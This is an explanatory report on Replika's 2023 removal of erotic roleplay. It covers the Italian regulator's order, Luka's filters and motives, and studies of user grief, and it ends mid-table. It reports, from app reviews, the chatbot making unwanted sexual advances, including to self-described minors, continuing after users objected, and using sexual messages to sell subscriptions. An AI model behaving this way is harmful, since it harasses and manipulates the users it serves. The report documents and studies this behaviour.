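# Replika's 2023 removal of erotic roleplay and the dispute over user protection and user choice

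## Replika's romantic features and the Italian order of 2 February 2023

In February 2023 Luka, a San Francisco company, stopped the chatbots in its companion app Replika from engaging in erotic roleplay, meaning text exchanges in which user and chatbot act out sexual scenes. A few days earlier the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had restricted the app because of the risks it saw for children and emotionally fragile people. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, defended the removal on safety grounds. Many adult users protested, including some who had paid for the feature. The dispute is over when a company may override what adults want from a companion in order to protect them.

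### The app and how it produced a reply

Replika opened to the public in 2017. Users name a chatbot, design an animated avatar for it, set it up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor, and exchange messages with it. Kuyda came to the idea after her earlier chatbots, which recommended restaurants and forecast the weather, failed to catch on. Then a car struck and killed her friend Roman Mazurenko in Moscow, and she fed his messages into a neural network to create a chatbot that could imitate his writing. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial became an erotic roleplay phenomenon* (2023) retells this story as evidence that she never meant to build a sex app.

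Kuyda's descriptions of Replika's original aim are not entirely consistent. After the removal, she said it was platonic companionship and a mirror for the user's thoughts. But in *The Man of Your Dreams*, a 2023 feature in The Cut, she said "We wanted to build *Her*", referring to the film in which a lonely man falls in love with an AI assistant. The first version looked like a therapy app. Users wrote to a cartoon egg and could pay for conversations that, according to Kuyda, clinical psychologists from UC Berkeley had designed. People began using it for sex almost immediately, and the company added features to suit them.

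In the early years human writers scripted most of the chatbot's lines. A language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, gradually took over. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, pieced the sequence together from the developers' public statements. Luka began generating replies with OpenAI's GPT-2 in March 2020, got early access to the larger GPT-3 that June, and gave it up around January 2021. By August 2021 it was running its own version of GPT-2, which it had adjusted using feedback from users. (Replika's website, by January 2023, described the system as the company's own GPT-3 model plus scripted dialogue, so the exact model at the time of the dispute is uncertain.)

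Luka later explained the feedback loop to the Garante, the Italian regulator, which recorded the explanation in a decision on the same app, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). When a user sends a message, the model generates a response based on it and the last few messages. The user can mark that response as "like", "dislike", "love", "funny", "meaningless" or "offensive", and rate the conversation as happy, neutral or sad. Luka collects these marks along with short snippets of the surrounding chat, removes names and other identifiers, shuffles the snippets, and trains the model further on the result.

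The replies a user receives therefore depend partly on what other users have rewarded. If enough people upvote flirtation, the model may flirt more with someone who never wanted it. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, and argue that a chatbot optimised on one group's reactions may serve other groups badly. They did not test this on Replika's model, and the mechanism remains plausible but undemonstrated.

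### How Luka sold romance

Replika's free version offered messaging with the relationship set to "friend". A subscription cost $69.99 a year, or about $300 for life, and let users change the setting to girlfriend, boyfriend, partner or spouse. It also included voice calls and an augmented-reality mode that projected the avatar into the user's room. Subscribers could also engage in sexting, flirting and erotic roleplay, according to Vice's *‘My AI Is Sexually Harassing Me’* (2023), Samantha Cole's report that first drew wide attention to the app's sexual behaviour. Most subscribers chose a romantic status, and users could buy a $20 ring from the in-app shop to mark an engagement to their avatar.

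Published figures on the size of this business differ. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, a March 2023 Reuters report by Tong, gave the company's count as 2 million total users, 250,000 of them paying. The Cut's feature reported 2 million *monthly* users, 5 percent of them paying, which would be 100,000. One Reuters account put revenue at around $2 million a month, while The Cut put it at $35 million for 2022. On any of these numbers, subscriptions mattered a great deal to the company, and romance was a large part of what subscribers were buying.

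According to an update log compiled by users, Luka enabled avatars to send selfies in September 2022. At first, only female avatars could send erotic ones, but male avatars could too from December. Users called the erotic pictures "spicy selfies". They showed a thin, large-breasted body in lingerie and never a face, and one Reddit user traced them to a database of illustrations sorted by skin colour and pose. They did not include nudity, which Apple polices strictly in its App Store. App reviewers described a sales routine in which the chatbot sent a blurred picture that the user had not asked for, followed by an offer to subscribe.

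Over the year before it removed erotic roleplay, Luka ran advertisements on Instagram, TikTok and other social media that promised "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". Some were in the style of memes from the message board 4chan. A company representative told PC Gamer that a single advertisement focusing on romance had run for less than two weeks and that Luka had withdrawn it. The magazine's reporter, who had seen the campaign in late 2022, thought this understated both the number of advertisements and their reach.

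Artem Rodichev, who worked at Replika for seven years and was its head of AI, told Reuters that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model. He said the company put more emphasis on such content once it realised that it could raise subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured anyone with promises of sex, saying, "We never promised any adult content." She said the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures as part of a short-lived experiment in "hot selfies", but she did not consider the pictures sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. She added that most of the advertising presented Replika as a helpful friend.

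Rodichev had by then left to run a rival chatbot company, so he had some stake in the story, but Replika's pricing supports his account. Luka told the Garante in May 2023 that it had put all adult content behind a paywall. It presented this as a protection for minors, but it also meant that users had to pay for the content. Kuyda's claim that sex was never the app's purpose may be true of 2017, but it is hard to reconcile with the product of late 2022, by which time advertisements had given subscribers reason to expect erotic roleplay.

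### The complaints of January 2023

By January 2023 some users were getting sexual messages they had not asked for. Vice found dozens of one-star App Store reviews complaining about this, though most of the app's reviews were positive. Such complaints went back almost two years, but many of the reviews dated from that month. "My ai sexually harassed me," one person wrote. Another, who claimed to be a minor, reported that the chatbot had asked about sexual preferences and written that it wanted to touch the user's "private areas". Cole then tried the app for about a month. Sexual content was supposed to be behind a paywall, but on the free tier, with the relationship set to friend, her chatbot flirted aggressively and proposed a "hug with a happy ending".

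Most of the people Cole interviewed were not asking for a ban. One woman, a rape survivor, downloaded Replika for company and found that it eased her depression, until the chatbot wrote that it had dreamed of raping her. With help from other users, she trained it to be gentler, and later tried a sexual roleplay that she described as something she had always dreamed of having. She thought the feature should exist but "shouldn't be a default thing". L.C. Kent, who deleted the app after a similar experience, wanted users to opt in to explicit interactions instead of struggling to opt out. Their complaint was about consent, and is compatible with keeping erotic roleplay for adults who choose it.

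Namvarpour and colleagues later tried to study the problem systematically. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US version of the Google Play Store, covering September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short reviews as uninformative and long ones (over 68 tokens, or word-pieces) to reduce processing costs, then used sentiment-detection software to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105 reviews.

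To find the relevant complaints, the researchers defined online sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two people labelled 500 reviews by this definition and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, labelled the same 500, and its labels agreed well with the human ones (a kappa score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers then ran the model on the whole set, and it flagged 1,040 reviews. The human annotators read all of these, rejected 240 as false positives and kept 800.

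| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's own | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual messages used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failure of safeguards such as downvotes, "stop" or the friend setting | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
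| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

A review could fall under more than one heading. In 21 of the 800 reviews, the writers identified themselves as minors, including one who was in elementary school. Some reviewers had chosen a sibling setting to avoid advances but got them anyway. Others had paid for the romantic setting and still found the chatbot too aggressive.

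Harassment complaints peaked at 2.97 percent of monthly reviews in December 2022, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies. (The paper gives the date as December 2023, which must be an error, since its data end in October of that year.) Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted sexual content in February 2023. This timing suggests a link between the sexual features and the complaints, but new models, new selfies, the advertising campaign and then heavy press coverage all arrived within a few months of one another, and a count of reviews cannot separate their effects.

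The study also cannot show how common the behaviour was. People who write angry reviews are not a representative sample of users, and the filter for negative sentiment removed anyone who was content with the sexual side of the app. The count may also be too low, because the annotators checked only the reviews that the model flagged, not the roughly 34,000 that it passed over, and the length limit excluded the most detailed accounts. Google Play gives no ages, so the 21 minors are identified only by their own statements. The 800 reviews do establish that the complaint was recurrent and specific, and that the controls Luka had given users often failed to stop the behaviour.

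### What the Garante ordered

The Italian order came out of the same publicity. The Garante published it as *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), in Italian with an English version. The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed it alone under an urgency procedure, and it would lapse unless the full panel ratified it within thirty days.

The order first cites press reports of journalists' tests on Replika, which had pointed to risks for minors and emotionally vulnerable people. In those tests, the app had no filter for children and gave them replies unsuited to their stage of development. The Garante itself then found that the sign-up form asked for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age, and that the app did not block users who said they were underage. It also noted app-store reviews that complained of sexually inappropriate content.

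Replika's age rules were inconsistent. The two main app stores listed it as suitable for people over 17. Luka's terms of service banned children under 13 and allowed older minors to use it with permission from a parent or guardian. The privacy policy mentioned only children under 13, whose data Luka said it did not knowingly collect. The sign-up form would have let a fifteen-year-old register even without a parent's consent.

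Luka later disputed part of this, telling the Garante that the mobile app had refused under-18s even before February 2023. The Garante rejected that claim in its 2025 decision, which also fined the company, and found that Luka had no age check at registration or during use as of 2 February 2023.

Luka marketed Replika as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety, learn to cope with stress and look for love. The Garante reasoned that such features act mainly on a person's mood and could therefore increase the risk to fragile users. This is the only part of the order that treats adults as needing protection, and its argument is thin, a single sentence that cites no study and does not define who counts as fragile. In *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (Pollina and Coulter, 2023), Jen Persson, director of the children's privacy group Defend Digital Me, argued more concretely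 that tools designed to influence a child's mood should count as health products and meet the safety standards for them. The Garante did not go that far, and as a data protection authority it had to put its objections in terms of personal data.

The Italian data protection authority issued the order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It found that Luka's privacy policy breached Article 13 by leaving out essential information about how the company used data, especially children's data. The order also cites Articles 5 (basic principles, such as lawfulness and transparency), 6 (the need for a legal basis), 8 (children's consent to online services), 9 (sensitive data, such as information about health or sex life) and 25 (building data protection into a product from the start).

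Article 6 allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds. An app like Replika would naturally rely on contract, because the user has signed up for a chatbot that cannot answer without processing the user's messages. But under Italian law, minors lack the capacity to make a contract for a service that involves handing over a substantial amount of personal data. Whatever ground Luka had for adults, it therefore could not rely on contract for children, and its privacy policy was too vague for the authority to identify another ground.

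The Garante narrowed this line of reasoning in 2025. It dropped the charge concerning children's consent because Luka did not offer the service to minors and so had no duty to find a legal basis for processing their data. It upheld the charge that Luka had failed to keep minors out, leaving the part of the case about children based on the missing age check.

The order has two operative parts. The first, a temporary limitation of processing, barred Luka from processing the personal data of users in Italy while the inquiry ran, effective the day Luka received the order. The Garante applied the limitation to adults as well as minors, citing the app's lack of any means of verifying age and the other infringements. Replika cannot reply to a message without processing it, so the limitation amounted to a shutdown in Italy, and Luka blocked access from the country in the app and on its website.

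The second part of the order gave Luka 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to submit anything that might justify the violations. Defying the limitation could bring criminal penalties as well as a fine, and failing to respond could also bring a fine. Pollina and Coulter reported that the maximum fine was 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

The 20 days were a deadline for Luka to reply, though they are easy to misread as a deadline for removing erotic content because press summaries mentioned them alongside the threat of a fine. The order did not tell Luka to remove erotic content for adults, in Italy or anywhere else. It mentioned sexual material only as evidence that children and vulnerable people were getting unsuitable replies. Some accounts nevertheless linked the order to the removal, which came after it. *Hot Bot Turns Cold*, a news item from the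 education company DeepLearning.AI, said the change "followed a notice" to Luka of a violation of EU law, and Namvarpour and colleagues write that the developers restricted erotic roleplay in response to the Italian ban. The order did not apply to an adult subscriber in Denver or London, but Luka ended erotic roleplay for those subscribers too. Kuyda said that decision had nothing to do with the ban.

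## The removal and the argument over safety, February and March 2023

### How users found out

Most users learned that Replika had removed erotic roleplay when they tried it and were refused. In late January 2023, some had worried that a coming upgrade would restrict romantic relationships. Kuyda told them, "It's an upgrade - we're not taking anything away!" A blogger who writes as GiovanH quotes this reply in an angry essay and says that features were already breaking that month.

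News of the Italian order spread on 3 February. Within days, as The Conversation reported, users in all countries were describing the loss of erotic roleplay. On about 9 February Kuyda wrote on Reddit that Luka had introduced "additional safety measures and filters". She did not say what they filtered. (The date is approximate because Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (2023), which quotes the post, places it six days before its own mid-February publication.)

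The first plain confirmation came from an administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users, who said Luka had asked for a message to be passed on: "ERP will not be returning." The blog Roll to Disbelieve quotes a user who asked on 11 February why the news had not come from Luka itself. "These filters are here to stay," Kuyda posted the next day. She added that she wanted a companion that made people feel better, which required a safe service, and that "it's impossible to do so while also allowing access to unfiltered models". Know Your Meme's *Replika AI Shuts Down Erotic Role Play, Community Shares Suicide Prevention Resources* (2023), published on 14 February, gives the same order of events. Vice was therefore wrong to report that Kuyda had not publicly addressed the change, though she had done so late and in general terms.

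### What the filters did

Replika's *Creating a safe Replika experience*, an undated post on the company's blog, describes software that sorts every message by the user or the model into one of five classes: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. The reply depends on the class and on other factors, such as the relationship setting. A separate tool lets staff write fixed responses to a sensitive subject while they retrain the model, which takes longer. The post never mentions erotic roleplay, but these two tools could produce what users saw.

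Replika answered sexual messages with stock lines, such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with", quoted by Tong, and "let's change the subject", quoted by Vice. Some users found that the chatbot still made advances, then gave a scripted refusal when they responded. One user called the result "nanny says no". This behavior is what one would expect if Luka had added a filter without changing the underlying model, which had learned to flirt.

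Kuyda told Tong that she meant to draw the line at "PG-13 romance", which should have allowed affection, but the filters often blocked more than sexual content. According to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, users complained on Reddit that the filters sometimes blocked non-erotic relationship talk too. TheGamer found that most romantic subjects were off limits. An open letter of 11 February complained of "a filter being dropped onto every curse word". One person who had used the app for more than three years described checking each comment twice to avoid setting off a script. A Luka representative told PC Gamer that the company had found several bugs in the new filters and quickly fixed them.

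Replika's responses also changed from day to day. When Vice tested its own Replika on a Tuesday in mid-February, the chatbot mostly deflected requests for sex, but the next day it suggested a make-out session. The "spicy selfies" had stopped. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his chatbot in the app, told Tong that he sometimes saw glimpses of its old personality before it went cold again. He suspected that code updates were the cause. Luka was also moving people to a new language model, and one user reported that the new version wrote "we are not a couple". When shown a screenshot that called it the user's wife, it replied that its "decision is final". Because the filters, repairs and new model arrived together, users could not tell which had changed their companion.

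### Why Luka did it

Kuyda told Tong that neither the Italian ban nor investors had prompted the decision. The Decoder reports her saying that Luka had been working on the filters long before the order. "No one pressured us at all," she said in a podcast interview with Labenz and Torenberg, *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, recorded soon after the outcry began. She said the change had slightly reduced Luka's revenue, but also that "more scrutiny towards AI" had played a part in the decision.

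The timing makes the denial hard to accept at face value, but it also fits other explanations. The refusals became widespread within days of an order that carried the threat of a fine, and The Decoder pointed out that the ruling could be extended to the rest of Europe. However, *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a study of harmful chatbot behaviour, attributes the shutdown to users' outrage over unwanted sexual advances. Al-Sibai, in *Users Furious as AI Girlfriend App Suddenly Shuts Down Sexual Conversations*, wrote that the shutdown came "after lots of bad press". The Garante had also acted on press reports, so the order and the removal may have had a common cause, rather than one causing the other.

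There is also weak evidence that the change began before the order. When Luka restored erotic roleplay for existing users in March, it offered them the version of the app from before 31 January. If that was the last version without the new filters, Luka had started replacing it before the Garante acted on 2 February. But the cut-off may only mark the arrival of the new language model. The speed of the removal isn't strong evidence of earlier preparation either, since a company with a message classifier and a tool for scripted replies could have blocked a subject in days.

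The most useful documents are two letters from Luka that the Garante summarised in its April 2025 decision. In the first, dated 3 March 2023, Luka said it had complied with the order by blocking access from Italy and had begun work on stronger age verification, automated detection of minors from their conversations, and better moderation of inappropriate content. The summary of this letter does not mention the removal of erotic roleplay, which was already in force everywhere.

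On 31 March Luka wrote to the Garante again, this time asking it to lift the restriction. Among the measures it had taken "with specific reference" to the order, Luka listed limiting sexual conversations to people who were active users on 1 February 2023. Yet less than two weeks earlier, Kuyda had told the press that cleaning up the app had nothing to do with the ban.

That is awkward for Luka, but it falls short of proving why the company acted in February. A company trying to get back into a market has every reason to list whatever might please the regulator, including steps it took for other reasons. The limit in the letter was also the partial one that remained after the March restoration. And if Luka had removed erotic roleplay to satisfy the Garante, the letter of 3 March was the obvious place to say so. (It may have done so under "moderation", since only the Garante's summary is public.)

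Kuyda's denial also casts doubt on her earlier promise. If Luka had planned the filters long before 2 February, it was preparing them when she assured users in late January that nothing was being taken away, though she may have been speaking only about the upgrade. If the company had not yet decided, it changed its mind within about two weeks, and the order is an obvious possible reason.

Some users guessed that Luka was clearing the way for a sale, or that Apple and Google had objected. Others suspected a plan to sell romance separately, and Roll to Disbelieve considered this confirmed when Kuyda announced a dedicated romance app in March. Kuyda said the idea for the app came from users' reactions to the removal. GiovanH argues that Luka delayed a clear statement so that it could keep selling subscriptions for a feature it had already decided to end. Kuyda had said on 3 February that the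 sexual advertising campaign was over. Users did report seeing such advertisements days after the filters arrived, but poor coordination would explain this as well as a deliberate plan would.

The likeliest account is that press and regulatory scrutiny hastened a step Kuyda was already inclined to take. No published document settles it.

### Kuyda's case and the replies to it

Kuyda defended the removal most fully in the podcast. Around 2018, she said, some users began taking conversations beyond flirting, and Luka's first reaction was to stop them. It relented after hearing from people who were disabled, or who had lost a partner and were not ready for intimacy with another person. At that time scripts and stored replies made up about 90 percent of the product. By 2023 a model generated about 90 percent, and the company found it much harder to predict or control what the chatbot would write.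 In a Vice interview of 17 February, which PC Gamer quotes, she said it was "just hard to make that experience safe for everyone".

She did not condemn erotic chatbots. She thought that somebody should build them and that they might one day be both unfiltered and safe. But Luka led the market, and she wanted it to set the standard and if necessary "overdo" safety. (She has kept her preference for self-regulation: Rödder (2026), in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, reports her view that industry standards, not lawmakers, should guide AI therapy apps.)

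GiovanH's main reply is that Kuyda never said what the danger was. He asks "What was unsafe?" and what would have made it safe. The objection is fair, because Kuyda's public statements identify no particular incident involving erotic roleplay and offer no measure by which the new version was safer. GiovanH also denies that users were asking for "unfiltered" models, since Replika had had filters before. But he is wrong to conclude that nobody was unsafe and the company was merely uncomfortable. Namvarpour and colleagues found hundreds of complaints about unwanted advances, some from people who said they were minors. Had Kuyda relied on complaints like these, she could have named a specific danger, but she would also have faced the question of why Luka did not stop only the unwanted advances.

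GiovanH reproduces an open letter, written the day after her 12 February post, that proposed a way to do roughly that. Luka was already planning a switch between its old and new language models, and the writer suggested letting adults use the same kind of switch to opt in to intimacy. The March restoration let existing users switch back to the old version, which showed that something close to this was technically possible.

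Kuyda's answer to the general idea was that one app cannot serve everyone. She said her grandmother could not talk about the grandchildren in the same place where somebody else was looking for sex. Once a company allows adult content, she argued, users pull the whole product towards it. Labenz asked whether she meant a feedback effect, in which some users' erotic chats changed how the chatbot behaved towards others. That would have been her best safety argument against an opt-in switch, because a switch on one person's account does not stop that person's ratings from training a shared model. She did not make that argument, and instead explained the pull by saying that people wanted "a little bit more of separation", which is a reason for having two products but has little to do with safety.

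Labenz also put to her the case for staying in the business, which was that Luka had years of experience with these users and cared about them, and that a run-of-the-mill pornographer would probably take its place if it left. She replied, "Replika is my baby," and explained that she had built it for something else. A founder is entitled to that preference, but it does not resolve the worry about where the users would go.

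The open letter also asked how filtering intimacy "while continuing to allow violence and drug use" promoted safety. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* reports that when a user asked whether it was acceptable to hit a sibling with a belt, Replika replied, "I'm fine with it". Luka's safety post describes training the model on several hundred example answers, some of them meant to stop it condoning violence. But the company blocked sexual talk while relying on gradual retraining to reduce violent talk, and it never explained why sex between a consenting adult and a chatbot needed the harsher treatment.

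Kuyda described the people who were upset as "a small minority". In the same podcast she estimated that about 40 percent of users wanted a romantic partner, though they did not necessarily want erotic roleplay. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, found that sexual and erotic roleplay was the main topic of less than 8 percent of posts about relationships. Companionship and romance were each the main topic of roughly six times as many. This is limited support for Kuyda's claim, because some of the forums ban explicit material and people may keep sex out of public posts. The researchers also gave each post a single topic, so a post about companionship that also described erotic roleplay counted only as companionship. The study covered only public posts, so it cannot establish how many people used the feature or would miss it.

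### Paternalism, broken promises and lack of notice

The critics usually made several complaints at once, and these need separating because different remedies would meet them.

One complaint is that Luka broke a promise. People who had bought a year's subscription in January, partly for erotic roleplay, lost that feature in February. According to GiovanH, there were no automatic refunds, and customers had to dispute the charge with Apple individually. Vice found that some got their money back. This complaint would stand even if the removal had been right on safety grounds, just as a manufacturer that recalls a dangerous product still owes its buyers a refund. Refunding everyone, or keeping the feature until existing subscriptions ran out, would have largely resolved it, but would have done little for the user who wrote to Kuyda that he did not care about the money and wanted his friend back.

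Luka also gave users no warning. PC Gamer found no patch notes or official communication about the change when it began. Kuyda had reason to expect the reaction. She told Labenz and Torenberg that the outcry had been "insane" when Luka once took away users' ability to choose a profile picture for their chatbot. She expected people to be extremely upset when they lost something they were attached to. The lack of warning was the basis for the charge that the removal was itself unsafe. Moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit were soon posting links to suicide hotlines. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the moral standing of AI systems, argues that Luka should have had support in place before it altered any companion's personality. It also argues for limits on changing a companion without the user's consent, which is a much stronger demand because it would give each user something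 like a veto over safety updates.

Full refunds and six months' warning would not have removed the paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. But much of what Kuyda said was not paternalistic. Keeping children out protects children, stopping unwanted advances protects the people who receive them, and declining to run an adult business is a decision about one's own company. Overriding consenting adults for their own sake would be justified only if erotic roleplay endangered them, and Kuyda hardly argued that it did.

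Richard, a Replika customer, told Insider in comments quoted by GiovanH that losing his Replika had sent him into a "sharp depression, to the point of suicidal ideation". He also doubted that Replika had ever been safe "in its original form", because people are so easily manipulated emotionally, and he now considered it "a psychoactive product that is highly addictive". His is a single account, but it raises problems for both sides. If he is right, adults' wish to keep the feature is weaker evidence that it was good for them. But the danger he describes is attachment, which a filter on sexual content leaves largely in place. His own crisis also came when Luka intervened, which suggests that suddenly taking away a product people depend on can harm them.

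### Would age checks have been enough?

If the Garante's concern was children, the obvious alternative was to keep them out and leave the app unchanged for adults. Kuyda said on the podcast that the app "was always age-gated", but the Garante later found that it had no age check when the order was issued. By the end of March, Luka had added an age gate to every sign-up page and a waiting period to keep rejected children from immediately trying a different date of birth.

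The Garante's terms suggest that this was most of what it wanted. In June 2023 it set six conditions for lifting the restriction. Three dealt with age: the gate, the waiting period, and a plan for keeping under-18s out. The others required a clearer privacy policy, an easy way for users to exercise their data rights, and a plan for letting them report inappropriate replies. None required Luka to end sexual conversations for adults. But Luka had promised eight days earlier to stop such conversations in Italy and to offer a paid version there that was romantic but not sexual, so the Garante may have seen no need to demand this.

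Age gates are also easy to get past. A fifteen-year-old can enter a false year of birth, and Luka's waiting period lasted only 24 hours. The company's backup was to look for users who mentioned in conversation that they were under 18, but the version it described to the Garante in July sent these users back to the age gate, where the same false date would work again. Luka suggested that the paid version in Italy would add a further check because customers had to enter payment card details. That is harder to get past, though a child can borrow a card.

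The order also cited the risk to emotionally fragile people, many of whom are adults. Better age checks would not have protected those adults, and they would not have helped the adults who told the chatbot to stop and found that it continued. Luka could have made the chatbot stop when told to without taking erotic roleplay away from people who wanted it.

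## Users' grief and what researchers measured

Travis Butterworth, the Denver leatherworker who had "married" his chatbot, began using Replika when the pandemic closed his business and left him lonely at home. He designed an avatar named Lily Rose, with pink hair and a face tattoo, and spent three years with it. He said his wife allowed this because she did not take it seriously. "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self," he told Tong after the removal. "And what breaks my heart is that she knows it." The isolation was the worst part for him, because he did not know how to tell anyone around him that he was grieving.

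Andrew McCarroll had started using the app, with his wife's blessing, while she was ill. He told Tong that Luka had "basically lobotomized" his Replika, and that "the person I knew is gone". Another user, quoted in *AI Gossip* (2025), likened the change to being in love with someone who "got a damn lobotomy". Reddit moderators posted suicide hotlines, a sign of alarm, but we can't infer from this how many people were at risk. Kuyda responded that users were never meant to get so involved.

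### Why users mourned a companion that still worked

After the change, these users still had the app, their account, and an avatar with the same name and face, but they felt that the companion was no longer the same one. Researchers call this perception identity discontinuity.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) suggests that people recognise a particular artificial agent by how it looks and sounds, how it usually behaves, and its role in relation to them. The February changes left Lily Rose's hair and tattoo as they were but altered the chatbot's usual behaviour. They also altered its role as a "wife", because it now answered affection with a stock refusal. Ru is writing about robots with bodies and offers this as a theory to be tested, but it fits what Replika users described.

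Users can grieve for a chatbot without believing it is a person. When another companion app, Soulmate, announced it was closing, the researcher Banks gathered accounts from its users. She told Scientific American that they knew they had been talking to a chatbot. Their attitude was roughly "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

Some users complained about the loss as customers whose product no longer served its purpose, rather than describing it as a bereavement. The title of Hanson and Bolthouse's 2024 study of the Reddit discussion quotes a comparison between Replika without erotic roleplay and the video game *Grand Theft Auto* without guns or cars. The study also recorded users saying that their Replikas' personalities had changed. Such a change could also have upset people on the free version, who had no erotic roleplay to lose because it was a paid feature.

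### How close users felt to Replika

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues have done the most detailed research on the removal. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026 as *Mourning the loss of AI companions*. An earlier version describes the individual studies more fully, and the figures below come from it unless otherwise stated.

The team first asked 101 Replika users to rate their relationships with the chatbot and with various people and products. The ratings covered satisfaction, social support and closeness. To rate closeness, users chose among seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three measures, and only a close family member scored higher than Replika. These users felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as they did to apps and brands. The researchers thought these users might be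 more reclusive than average. If so, Replika's high ranking may partly reflect how few other close relationships they had.

Next, 120 users imagined that their Replika had ceased to exist, then did the same for a pet, a car, and their favourite app, brand, voice assistant and game character. They rated on scales from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning without it. Replika averaged 64.03, lower than a pet at 74.80 but higher than everything else, including a favourite brand at 46.56.

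The researchers worried that people who were merely annoyed would express it by agreeing that they would "mourn", so they asked about disappointment and frustration first. Users' answers to those questions did not differ significantly between Replika and a favourite app or a car, but they expected to mourn Replika more than their car. This is good evidence that the attachment goes beyond ordinary consumer annoyance, although some people seem to have used "mourn" loosely, since even a brand scored almost 47 for mourning.

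Replika's chief executive helped the team post this survey on the company's official Reddit forum and Discord channel. People who follow a company's official channels are likely to be among its most devoted customers, and 49 percent of this sample regarded their Replika as a partner. Respondents were also imagining losing their companion entirely, whereas in February 2023 users still had their companions, which behaved differently.

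### Reddit before and after 3 February

To see how users reacted at the time, the team collected archived posts from January and February 2023 in every subreddit with "replika" in its name. They found 12,793 posts by 3,784 users and divided the posts at 3 February. Software labelled each post positive, negative or neutral and assigned it an emotion. The team also searched for refund requests and phrases associated with poor mental health, such as "I feel alone".

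| | Before 3 February (33 days) | From 3 February (26 days) |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 (25%) | 141 (38%) |
| Posts with mental-health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The percentages matter because the total number of posts tripled after the change. Posts per day quadrupled, since the second period was a week shorter. If mental-health terms had stayed as common as they were in January, the extra volume would have produced about 13 posts containing them. There were 63, up from four, so the count rose sixteenfold but the share of posts rose fivefold. Because the starting figure is so small, a rough calculation shows that the data are compatible with anything from a twofold to a fourteenfold increase in that share.

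The refund figures are much firmer, as 321 posts mentioned refunds, compared with the nine or ten expected at the earlier rate. Five times as many posts mentioned refunds as used mental-health terms. Anyone who reads the episode purely as mass bereavement has to explain this difference, though a person can grieve and also want a refund.

After the 2023 removal, the daily share of negative posts rose by an average of 11 percentage points. (The table shows 13 because pooling the posts gives busy days more weight.) The team made two comparisons to check whether this rise was routine. Over the same weeks of 2022, the share fell by one point, which counts against a seasonal explanation. It fell by four points after another Replika update, which added the "Ask Replika" feature in June 2023, so users did not simply complain about every change. After the removal, the negative share stayed above its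 earlier level on nearly every day until the data ended on 28 February.

These comparisons link the reaction to February 2023, but they can't separate the effect of removing erotic roleplay from that of other events at the time. News of the Italian order spread on 3 February, the date the researchers used to divide earlier posts from later ones, and the new filters and language model arrived at about the same time. The analysis also counts posts rather than people, so the negative share would rise if angry users who had rarely posted before began posting every day, even if nobody else's mood had changed.

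Two of the researchers then checked the automatic labels by hand. Of 100 posts the software had labeled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion. They also read 100 posts related to serious mental-health effects such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental-health struggle, but 32 of those attributed it to changes in Replika, and 24 specifically to losing it. The software also found more "joy" after the removal, but much of this was irony, nostalgia and tips for getting around the filters.

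The published version, *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), covers 54,861 posts and adds a second case, OpenAI's replacement of the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. It reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT ones. The later Replika figure matches the earlier analysis, but the starting figure is about half the earlier one. The rise is therefore 25 points in the published version and 13 in the earlier one, which shows how much such estimates depend on the dates chosen and the method of classification.

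Boles reports that about 20 percent of the Replika posts expressing attachment-related loss mentioned mental health. The 20 percent figure is compatible with the 0.65 percent in the table because it excludes posts about other subjects. It does not measure the share of Replika users whose mental health suffered. De Freitas cautions that the study captured language rather than clinical assessments, and that Reddit users are a self-selected group who probably react more strongly than the average person.

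### Experiments with an imagined update

Since the Reddit data could not establish cause, the team also ran an experiment with 320 users of AI companions. Most thought of their companion as a friend, and most had no subscription. All participants imagined that their companion had been updated. Some read that it thought and acted as before, while others read that it had "lost interest in any deep interactions", rejected attempts to hang out and was cold. Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the original version. The average mourning scores, again out of 100, were as follows.

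| | No option to revert | Option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.48 | 16.15 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.61 | 38.96 |

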